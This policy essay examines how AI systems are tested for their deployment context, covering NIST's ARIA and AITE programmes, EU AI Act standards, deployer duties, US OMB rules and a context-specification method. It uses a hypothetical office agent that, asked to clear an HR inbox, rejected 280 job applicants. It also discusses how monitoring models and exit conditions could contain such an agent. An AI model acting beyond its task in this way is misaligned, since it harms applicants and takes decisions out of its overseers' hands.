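Using the median instead of the mean raises application B's score. Its five user items in field testing scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of about 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46, below its red-teaming score, and the overall score would drop to 3.55. Whoever designs the tree therefore has some of the same power as whoever chooses the context. In the pilot, NIST also decided which questions counted towards validity only after the testing, and it says it may decide this in advance in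 future.

Among the user items, the zero is for revealing spoilers, so the testers strongly disagreed that application B had done so. The three scores of 5.00, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, probably correspond to the middle of the questionnaire's seven-point scale. Application B seems to have kept the plots secret without being especially useful. An employer choosing an assistant would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the overall score of 4.29.

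Even comparisons within a row need some care, because the three levels didn't use the same questions. Model testing involved no human testers, so its score depends on five annotation items alone. The human tests used those five and several others, one of which scored 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing for every application. Such a steady result probably reflects the question more than the applications. Averaging only the five shared items gives these scores:

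| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

On this measure, application B's worst results came from red teaming instead of field testing. The order of results across the tests stays the same for the other two applications. Application A still looks much safer with fixed prompts than with people, and application C still looks much riskier with fixed prompts.

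The prompts may explain part of this. NIST used five for Pathfinder, mostly about an ordinary trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore, which a travel application should handle well. It used eight for Meal Planner, and several were awkward, including a request for meat "the more raw, the better" and a question about cheese after the user had mentioned coeliac disease. Field testers could choose their own meals and may have chosen easier ones. If so, the pilot gives little reason to think that fixed prompts generally reveal more or fewer problems than field testers do. Different prompts could probably have reversed either result.

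In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Other organisations can now use the three levels themselves, presumably with their own scenarios. A hospital could test with medical records instead of using TV spoilers as a stand-in. It would have to decide which records and questions to include, as it would with a TEVV-Athlon.

### A testbed with undisclosed data

Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported the launch of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July. NIST's road map (2026) describes a closed environment in which the agency tests models on unpublished data, so that developers cannot train models on the answers. Participation is voluntary, but participants have to accept NIST's rules.

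NIST lets outsiders help choose the tests. A "data provider" brings a dataset that others can't access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and NIST supplies common metrics and scoring. In the early phases, NIST selects proposals based on how easy they are to add and their expected impact. A hospital could offer its own X-rays and learn how leading models perform on them, a test much closer to its deployment context than a public benchmark. A dataset that is easy to add is probably more likely to be selected than a messy one, although messy data may be more typical of actual use.

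The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets, including some sensitive but unclassified government data. It also plans a public leaderboard showing each model's score and the uncertainty in that score.

Keeping the test images secret makes these scores harder to game but also harder to apply elsewhere. A second hospital that sees a model at the top of the X-ray table can't check whether the images came from scanners and patients like its own. NIST could help by publicly describing each dataset, including where the data came from and whom it covers, without releasing the images. AITE would still measure only how a model performs a task on the supplied data. Radiologists may ignore a model's correct answers or trust its wrong ones, so the second hospital would still need to test the model with its own radiologists and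 software.

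## What technical standards specify and what they leave open

Neither the AI Act nor NIST's guidance specifies how many applications the shop tool's provider should test or what score is good enough. In the EU, technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. It is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance another way, which is riskier and probably more expensive, so many will treat the standards as mandatory.

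Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for high-risk AI through a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission gave them their instructions in the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers ten areas, including risk management, data, accuracy and robustness. The standards must contain testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable".

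### From a legal duty to a test plan

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. To make this concrete, the European Commission told the committee to write specifications under which providers select, declare, measure and validate their own accuracy metrics and levels. The Commission defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers.

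The committee then drafts clauses, and an annex maps each one to the article it supports. National standards bodies comment on the draft during the enquiry stage. After publication, the European Commission reviews the standard's substance and decides whether to cite it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is so far the only one in the AI Act series known to have completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including its testing.

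CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), shows how the procedure works, although the published wording may differ. The table applies the procedure to the shop tool, using the same invented figures.

| Step in the draft | What the provider might write |
| --- | --- |
| Determine the intended purpose | Rank applications for sales-floor and stockroom jobs in Irish supermarkets |
| Turn the purpose into a verifiable requirement | Prefer the same applicant as a panel of store managers |
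| Set a numerical limit or other measure for passing | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% |
| Set out the test conditions | 400 independent pairs of applications in English, default settings |
| Cover the foreseeable misuse already identified | A manager rejects everyone below tenth place unread |

The left column comes from the draft, and the provider writes the right column. A test documented this way is still better than an undocumented one, because another tester could repeat it and an authority could ask why the limit is 80%. But the provider could have chosen 65% and still had a numerical limit.

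The draft distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which also requires the specification to be adequate for the purpose. The example in the definition of validation is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for human serum. For the shop tool, verification would check whether it agrees with the managers often enough, while validation would also require that agreeing with managers be a good way to choose stockroom staff.

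Two clauses in the draft require more than a quick reading of the Act would suggest. One requires test plans to cover the misuse that the provider has identified as well as the intended purpose, so a provider following the draft couldn't deal with misuse only by putting a warning in the manual. The other requires the provider to validate even modifications that are not "substantial" before releasing them. In the hospital example, the vendor of the surgical risk model would therefore have to validate its planned recalibration, but not the alarms that another vendor built on top of the model.

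Outsiders have a weaker role under the draft. Providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which is only a recommendation, because standards use "shall" for requirements. In an example beside this clause, consulting workers and their representatives about recruitment systems is "essential", but an example doesn't create a duty. A provider can follow the draft without asking any applicant or employee whether it has chosen the right test conditions.

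### Where the other European standards stand

| Subject | Stage in late 2026 | Who sets the test conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published and cited | The provider, from the intended purpose, according to the enquiry draft |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft; German public enquiry closed on 11 November | The provider, which also decides what risk is acceptable |
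| Data (prEN 18284) | In development as of July | Probably the provider, using common metrics |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | Project began on 4 August | The provider selects the metrics under the Commission's request |
| Robustness | No separate draft among the main titles listed in July | Unsettled |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closest to addressing what counts as safe enough. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 7% of qualified applicants, a provider with a 5% limit would have to improve it, while one with a 10% limit could sell it. Both could follow the draft if they can justify their limits.

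According to a note in the draft, testers evaluate performance in the system's context of use. The draft's chapter on testing has separate parts on test plans and real-world testing, which it defines as testing in the "intended context of use or deployment environment". A trial in three supermarkets would count as real-world testing, but a laboratory test with old CVs would not. The draft uses the Act's definition of intended purpose, so the provider still decides which supermarkets the purpose includes. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from Germany's national standards body, DIN, gives the enquiry dates.

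The data standard will define metrics and methods for judging whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Measuring representativeness requires a population to compare the dataset with. If 10% of the CVs in a test set include foreign certificates, the set may match applicants across Ireland but be far from representative of applicants to a shop in central Dublin, where the share might be 35%. The standard can help measure that difference, but the stated purpose determines which group the provider's data has to match.

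Work on accuracy is much further behind. An earlier DIN project page shows that in 2025 the committee planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework". Part 2 is now about transparency. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, work on a separate accuracy part began in August 2026, sixteen months before the duties for recruitment systems start. The enquiry draft on quality management still referred readers to Part 2 for help with testing accuracy. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists no draft with "robustness" in its title among the committee's main projects.

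To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let some drafts skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. So if a trade union points out during the enquiry that a draft on testing ignores part-time workers, the first edition could still appear without a correction. That is a drawback, but providers would also be worse off if there were no standard when the duties begin.

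Standards may not have to leave so much open. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe that EU and US regulators require evaluation without defining it technically, which they attribute to evaluation methods changing quickly and depending closely on a system's design. This is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a standard, but a weaker one for leaving out the people and tasks the system will deal with. Supermarkets, for example, will still receive applications from school leavers and people returning from a career break, whichever model ranks them.

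The European Commission accepts that standards can't always consider each intended purpose, but it allows specifications for particular sectors. The committee could write one for recruitment that sets a minimum number of test cases for each common group of applicants. Shops, hospitals and banks hire differently, so the specification would have to leave the details to the provider. Among the main drafts in Luxembourg's July list, those limited to one type of system concern computer vision, which has many uses.

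### The international standards, and NIST's plan to add one

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, write voluntary AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation defines its own criteria for verification and validation. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has a managed process, but not that its hiring tool, for example, is accurate for any particular applicants.

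The certificate doesn't replace the European standard either. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British standards body BSI, that existing standards, including 42001, do not match the Act's quality management article as written. The European draft defines quality as compliance with the law, a narrower definition than management standards usually use.

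ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. Organisations that follow it describe the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse and deployment environment. An employer could use it to discover that its AI office assistant affects job applicants, but the employer would have to design the test. The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals directly with testing, and Portail Qualité lists it as under development. The series is meant for AI in general, so it is unlikely to specify which users or tasks a particular product should be tested with.

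NIST wants to contribute a broader testing standard through its "zero drafts" project. NIST writes a proposal with public input and submits it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members can rewrite the text, and NIST will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. NIST's *Outline* (2025) set out the plan for the standard. By the end of July 2026, NIST had published a full draft on documentation, but the testing proposal was still an outline.

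The proposed standard would provide a framework without prescribing methods. According to NIST, a developer can verify a system once it has a specification but can't validate it alone, because validation also requires knowing the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use the system.

The office assistant's developer, for example, could verify that it extracts the correct dates from 98% of CVs, but only the employer could validate that correct dates are enough for the way its HR staff choose between candidates. The outline suggests documenting what evaluators could not measure and how far the results generalise, but it doesn't assign the missing validation to anyone.

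The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit whose members include developers of advanced models, asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It argued that testers can't easily list such a model's capabilities and risks in advance, the way they can for a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays.

The Forum also wanted the standard to distinguish models from systems, because some risks "can only be meaningfully evaluated at the application layer". The Forum is backed by model developers, and here it concedes that a developer's own tests can't cover everything. But the request also suits those developers, because it leaves part of the testing to the firms that build and use applications.

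The Forum also asked for guidance on marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates compared with tools people already have. Measuring this raises the same problem as the uplift trials, which is choosing what to compare the model with. The Forum also recommended drawing on its reports about how its members test their models. These developers probably have the most experience with such tests, but a standard based on their practices would also adopt many of their choices about which dangers to examine.

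NIST's proposal could eventually affect European tests, because CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on international ones. The European Commission permits this only where the international standard is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. A general framework might easily meet that requirement, but European providers would still have to specify the conditions themselves.

### Two fields with written limits

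Carmakers similarly cannot test a car on every road in every kind of weather, so they define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, binds manufacturers that seek approval in the countries that apply it, including EU member states.

The regulation confines these systems to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Manufacturers can declare narrower conditions, for example by excluding heavy rain, and an approval authority checks their evidence. When the car is about to leave the permitted conditions, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to minimise risk, typically slowing to a stop.

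Medical devices also have written limits, but a device usually doesn't stop working outside them. In the United States, a manufacturer states a device's intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices against that use before sale. If the FDA has cleared software to find wrist fractures in adults, a doctor can generally use it on a child. The manufacturer isn't allowed to promote that use, and the software might not indicate that its accuracy figures no longer apply.

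The FDA takes a similar approach to models that companies use as evidence about drugs. Its non-binding guidance, which El Filali and Bedar describe, ties a model's credibility to its "context of use". Suppose a drug occasionally causes a dangerous reaction, and a company wants to use a model to choose which trial volunteers can go home after a dose. The company has to state whether it will use the model alone or with a blood test. If it uses the model alone, a mistake is more likely to hurt someone, so the company needs stronger evidence.

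| Case | Who writes the conditions | Who checks them | What happens outside them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated lane keeping | Regulators set outer limits and the manufacturer can narrow them | An approval authority, before sale | The driver takes over or the car minimises the risk |
| Medical device in the US | The manufacturer | The FDA, if the device needs its review | A doctor may proceed, but the manufacturer may not promote the use |
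| Model as evidence about a drug | The company that relies on it | The FDA, when it assesses the evidence | The company needs evidence for the new context |
| Shop tool under the AI Act | The provider | The provider before sale, and possibly an authority later | It may be misuse, or the employer may become the provider |

Lane keeping is the only case here in which the regulator writes part of the context. A carmaker can't say its system is for roads with cyclists and then avoid a difficult test by telling drivers to watch out for them. The medical examples are closer to the AI Act, since the company proposes the conditions. But an outside body normally examines those conditions before anyone relies on the result, whereas providers of recruitment tools assess themselves.

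### An operating domain for an office agent

An employer could write similar limits for the inbox agent from the earlier example, which was told to clear the HR inbox and rejected 280 job applicants. The AI Act's testing rules don't require such limits for an agent that isn't high-risk. The limits below are invented.

| Part of the domain | Limit | How the employer can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
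| Tools | Read one mailbox, check calendars and save drafts | Give the agent no other permissions |
| Data | Messages from the last 90 days, and no applicant database | Restrict its access rights |
| Actions | At most 20 drafts an hour, and a person sends every message | Use a counter and an approval button |
| Tasks | Answer routine mail, but do not compare or reject applicants | Use a second model to check requests and drafts |
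| Exit | Stop, list the completed actions and alert a named employee | Trigger this whenever software detects a breach |

This would make the agent much easier to test. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 configurations, while a fixed set allows only one. El Filali and Bedar point out that an agent's test input includes its task description, its tools and the initial state of its environment, such as the files it can see. If a tester leaves out a file path that the scoring program requires, the test partly measures whether the agent can guess that path. A written domain would give testers much of the information they need to avoid such mistakes.

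Ordinary software can check the limits on tools, data and actions without understanding the message, much as it can check a speed limit. An agent without permission to send email can't reject anyone by itself, but it could still draft all 280 rejections in 14 hours, and a busy employee might approve them without reading the applications.

The analogy with cars starts to fail with the limit on tasks. Carmakers have a common vocabulary in ISO 34503, which sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Two engineers would probably describe a wet motorway at night similarly. But if an HR employee asks the agent to "summarise these five CVs for the manager", one tester might call the task summarising and another might call it recruitment. Recruitment becomes a more accurate description if the agent leaves out the weaker candidates'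 experience, and nobody can tell from the request whether it will.

The agent may therefore leave its domain without anyone noticing. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a month, 100 of which involve comparing applicants, and a monitoring model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (invented figures). The monitor raises 288 alarms, 198 of them false, and misses 10 comparisons. An employee could review 288 alarms, but might well ask for a less sensitive monitor after so many false ones. A car can also misjudge its surroundings, but the manufacturer can check its sensors by measuring rainfall or speed. To check the agent's monitor, people would first have to agree on which requests count as comparisons.

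Stopping is also less reliably safe for an agent than for a car. A car that stops on a motorway creates some danger, but most people can recognise the safer outcome that stopping is meant to achieve. If an agent with broader permissions has cancelled half of a week's interviews before a monitor interrupts it, some applicants have lost their appointments and others may travel to interviews that have been cancelled. The exit condition would need to include repairing the damage, and testers would have to interrupt the agent at different points to see whether the repair works.

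It therefore makes sense to define an agent's domain mainly by what it can reach and do, and to treat limits on topics as a weaker second layer. A regulator could set an outer limit in the same terms, for example by requiring a person to approve every message the agent sends to a job applicant unless someone has tested the agent for recruitment. This would require a reliable way to recognise applicants. Recognising them is easy when their addresses are in a recruitment database and harder in a general inbox.

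The developer and the employer would have to write the rest of the domain together. The developer knows which combinations of tools it has tested, but the employer controls the mailbox and can give the agent access to the applicant database in seconds. The developer could ship the agent with the tested permissions as its defaults and warn customers when they go beyond them. An employer that went ahead anyway would know that the developer's test results no longer covered its agent.

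## What developers must disclose and what deployers must test

A warning like that helps only if the employer can find out what the developer tested. EU law provides several ways to pass this information along, but an employer may still learn little about the test conditions, and the AI Act doesn't require the employer to run its own tests. US federal agencies, which are also deployers, must test some AI before using it.

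### What a buyer learns from the instructions

From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider tested it against, and any known circumstances that could change that level. They must also cover foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and any later changes the provider planned for in the first conformity assessment.

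A supermarket that buys the shop tool would therefore learn that the tool agreed with a panel of store managers on 85% of pairs of applicants for sales-floor and stockroom jobs. It might not learn that only 40 of the 400 pairs involved applicants under 18, because the developer must give details of the test data and figures for specific groups only "when appropriate". A supermarket that hires mostly school leavers would want to know this before relying on the 85% figure.

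The provider puts the test reports in the technical documentation, which it keeps for the authorities. Annex IV requires this file to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and dated and signed reports. A customer can ask to see the file, but Article 13 gives the customer no right to see it.

### What model developers pass on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has entitled companies that build products on a general-purpose model to documentation from the model's provider. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these companies need to understand a model well to integrate it and meet their own duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

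Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the input and output formats and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training and testing data. The list does not include test results, so a start-up building a CV-ranking tool could learn what kind of text the developer tested the model on but not how well the model did.

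The start-up could argue for more, because Article 53 also requires the documentation to convey the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XI requires providers of models with systemic risk to write up their evaluation methods and results, but that document is for the AI Office and national authorities, on request.

The employer with the office assistant is worse off than the start-up. It isn't building a system, so it is entitled to nothing under Article 53. If the assistant's provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, Article 13 doesn't apply either. In that case, neither article entitles the employer to test results, even if its HR staff use the assistant to compare applicants every day.

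### What suppliers agree to share

Article 25(4) covers suppliers whose tools, services or components go into a high-risk system. The system's provider and the supplier must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. (Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.)

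Suppose the shop tool's provider buys the software that turns CVs into structured records. The agreement could require the supplier to list the CV layouts it has tested and report the error rate for each. That would reveal in advance that the software drops jobs from unfamiliar foreign layouts. But the article doesn't prescribe such a clause, and a small provider may have little power to insist on one from a much larger supplier.

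Long supply chains make this harder. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a provider may be unable to identify every upstream supplier, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposes passing information along the chain through direct contracts, with the most sensitive material going only to regulators. It also recommends that the AI Office write voluntary model contract terms. This is practical, but each firm can pass on only what it received, so one uninformative contract near the start of the chain would leave every later firm uninformed.

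### NIST's templates for public documentation

Published documentation would help the employer more, because it doesn't depend on a contract or on the employer's place in the chain. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which NIST released in July 2026, provides draft templates designed for eventual submission as an international standard. The templates are voluntary, but a developer that claims to follow them must meet their requirements.

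The basic template for models has eight main fields, and a developer must fill in only the one that identifies the model. "Governance" is recommended, and the other six, including "Intended Use" and "Evaluation", are optional. A document that gives little more than a model's name and version could therefore conform.

NIST also offers a stricter default profile, a more detailed version of the template. It recommends describing the intended use, evaluation methods and results, and calls for known limitations if people are likely to try the model on something it does badly. The HR department is a good example of such users. A developer that reports results separately for several tasks must state which task each set of results covers. But a developer can leave all the recommended fields empty and still conform.

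The profile is stricter about datasets than about models. If a dataset has at least one defined use, its documentation must describe how the developer checked that the data suit that use. For a model, the equivalent evidence is only recommended. But anyone may write a tighter profile. A group of employers could draft one for hiring that requires test results on comparing applicants, and could refuse to buy from developers that don't complete it.

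A larger limitation is that the templates describe only the model, not the output filters and other components that turn it into an office assistant. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) says that researchers have studied the documentation of whole systems less, which makes it harder to standardise, and describes such documentation as a natural future extension.

According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist. For deployers, CDT has the better argument, since HR staff use the model only as part of a larger system. NIST could still be right that a detailed template would be premature, but a single recommended field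 naming the system in which the developer tested the model would take little work.

| Document | Who receives it | Is it binding? | What it reveals about testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployers of high-risk systems | On providers, from December 2027 | Purpose, accuracy and metric; details by group "when appropriate" |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Companies that build on the model | On model providers, now | Type and origin of test data, but not necessarily results |
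| Supplier agreement (Article 25(4)) | The high-risk system's provider | On both parties, once the high-risk duties begin | Whatever the parties agree is necessary |
| NIST's draft templates | The public | No | Possibly nothing; methods and results if the developer follows the recommendations |

### What EU deployers have to do

Article 26 sets out deployers' main duties, and none of these requires them to test a high-risk system before using it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it. It must also monitor how the system operates and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. These duties, like those in Article 13, will apply to recruitment from December 2027.

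A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A supermarket might check a month of its applications against the manual and find that a fifth are in Polish, although the tool is for applications in English. The supermarket would then know that it is using the tool outside the tested conditions, but not how often the tool gets the Polish applications wrong.

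Monitoring a hiring tool isn't a substitute for testing it. A store manager sees how well the people it ranked highly do the job, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done it. If the tool consistently underrates applicants who have taken career breaks, the manager may see no sign of it.

A provider may be able to create a duty to test by including one in the instructions. If the instructions require each new customer to run 50 of its own past applications through the tool and compare the results with its managers' choices, a customer that doesn't do so arguably breaks Article 26. Fifty cases would give only a rough figure, but they would probably be enough to show whether the tool fails badly on local applications. Providers have some reason to avoid this requirement because it makes the product more trouble to buy.

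Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The requirement covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. It also covers deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Other deployers, such as an ordinary supermarket, don't have to do one.

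The assessment is the closest thing in the Act to a deployer's own description of the deployment context. A public hospital that ranks applicants for nursing posts would have to describe the process in which it uses the tool, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups this use may affect. It would also have to describe the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

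But the hospital doesn't have to test anything. It could write that the tool may undervalue nurses who trained abroad, and plan how to handle complaints, without measuring whether the tool does so. When it assesses the risks, it must take into account the information the provider supplied under Article 13, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the provider has already carried out. A document that was supposed to give the hospital's own view of the context can therefore include the provider's view.

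### US agencies have to test high-impact AI

The US government gives its own agencies a stronger duty. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo binds federal agencies, including when they buy AI from a vendor, but not the vendors. Its testing rules don't cover intelligence agencies, and the memo doesn't apply to AI in national security systems.

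For "high-impact" AI, OMB requires pre-deployment testing and plans for reducing risk "that reflect expected real-world outcomes". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The quoted requirement could apply to both the tests and the plans, or only to the plans. The first reading makes more sense, since it is hard to plan for real conditions from an unrealistic test.

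Agencies often lack access to the source code, model or data of the AI products they buy. In that case, OMB requires them to test by other methods, "such as querying the AI service and observing the outputs", or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. Querying needs little more than an ordinary account. For example, an agency could run 200 pairs of old applications through a hosted assistant and compare its choices with those of experienced staff.

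The second method is riskier because the vendor sees the test. OMB also encourages agencies in the memo to make sure vendors don't train their systems directly on the test data. An agency could reduce the risk by keeping back half its cases and running those itself a few months later.

Besides testing, the minimum practices include an impact assessment, which must describe the intended purpose and whether the data and the model suit it. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor for changes in the context of use, and the assessment must explain when the agency will test again after a significant modification. OMB counts a significant change of context or purpose as a significant modification, even if the software stays the same.

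Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

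The memo still appears to be in force. The government's personnel agency based its hiring guidance on it in August 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in line with parts of it that autumn. A later memo on buying language models, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), expires two years after it was issued unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but that expiration clause applies only to the later memo.

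### How the duty shrinks in hiring

Whether an agency has to test a hiring tool depends on whether the tool's output counts as a "principal basis" for a decision under OMB's definition of high-impact AI. OMB presumes that AI used for employment decisions is high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use doesn't meet the definition if it documents why.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has encouraged agencies to do this. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that OPM concludes in a memo of 27 August 2026 that evaluating applicants with AI is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that AI is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal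 Hiring Process*, OPM tells agencies to apply the minimum practices or request a waiver for uses that remain high-impact.

OPM wants to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. It also thinks agencies have read the high-impact standard too cautiously. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Alder that the guidance was generally a positive step, but that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will logically have a big influence on the decision and still escape the safeguards.

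The exemption makes sense in principle if an official reads every application. But suppose 300 people apply, the AI recommends 20, and the official carefully reads only those 20 files. The AI's ranking was then effectively the only basis for rejecting the other 280 people. An agency that claims the exemption should at least check how many low-ranked files its officials open. Without that check, it is skipping the test on the assumption that its officials review applications independently.

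*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer at Homeland Security can now waive any requirement in the department's directive, even a prohibition. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving a test should still apply. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects a capable officer to find a justification anyway.

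Following M-25-21, the directive also tells the department to share its AI models and code across government. Tom Bowman of CDT warned that one office may pick up a model that another office built and tested for a different mission. Reuse saves money, and OMB also wants agencies to share performance assessments. But a model that sorts travellers' enquiries well may be poor at choosing whom to investigate for fraud, which the old test would not have measured. If the new use is high-impact, OMB's rules require testing for that use.

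The Federation of American Scientists notes that M-25-21 leaves agencies to build more of their own compliance structures than the previous administration's memo did, which makes consistent implementation harder. If two agencies bought the same hiring tool, one could test it while the other documents why it doesn't have to.

### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

Colorado tried to write a similar division of labour into law for private companies. Under its 2024 AI act, developers of high-risk systems would have had to tell deployers about intended and harmful uses, known limitations, and how they had evaluated the system. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments, including the metrics they used to evaluate performance. For a hiring tool, the developer would have explained how it tested the tool, and the employer would have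 considered whether that test fitted its own jobs.

That version never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The split in duties appears to remain, because developers must still give deployers documentation, while deployers must notify people and offer human review of adverse decisions. The new law appears to drop the deployer's impact assessment, which was the requirement closest to testing.

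| Deployer | Must it test before use? | What it must do instead or as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU company using high-risk AI (Article 26) | No | Follow instructions, check input data it controls, oversee and monitor |
| EU public body, and some private deployers (Article 27) | No | Also assess the impact on fundamental rights |
| US federal agency using high-impact AI (M-25-21) | Yes, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies | Also complete an impact assessment and monitor |
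| Colorado company from 2027 | Apparently not | Notify people and offer human review |

### How a deployer can write the context down

An agency or employer that wants to test has to decide what matters in its own setting, and most have no method for that. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a non-binding method to use before choosing any test or metric.

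The example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI system for hiring. The operator has 1,000 employees and recruits Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical job, in 20 regions under time pressure. The system ranks applicants or predicts their success in the job, and HR staff can ask a chatbot about the applicants.

The operator first gathers inputs, such as its organisation chart, HR policies, the vendor's documents and a list of the people involved or affected. It then finds out what those people care about and how the work is really done, a step called elicitation. The team interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, maps the hiring process, and tries out the scores and chatbot answers with selected HR staff. A language model can search the documents, but Holmes and colleagues think unwritten knowledge, such as workarounds and time pressure, typically has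 to come from people.

The team then defines each concern as a construct, a property that can be observed or measured indirectly, and links it to possible indicators. The first two columns below follow their example, but the indicators are invented.

| What people ask | Construct | Possible indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per completed shortlist, including corrections |
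| Are employees relying on it too much? | Over-reliance | Share of planted ranking errors that screeners catch |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to explain a bad hire, and whether they could see the reasons for the ranking |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified groups |

The result is a Context Brief, a short document that records the people involved, the decision points, the constraints, how the tool is likely to affect decisions, and what nobody knows yet. The sample brief notes that HR staff are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. It lists as unknown how often staff override the ranking, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether staff read the chatbot's summary before or after the application.

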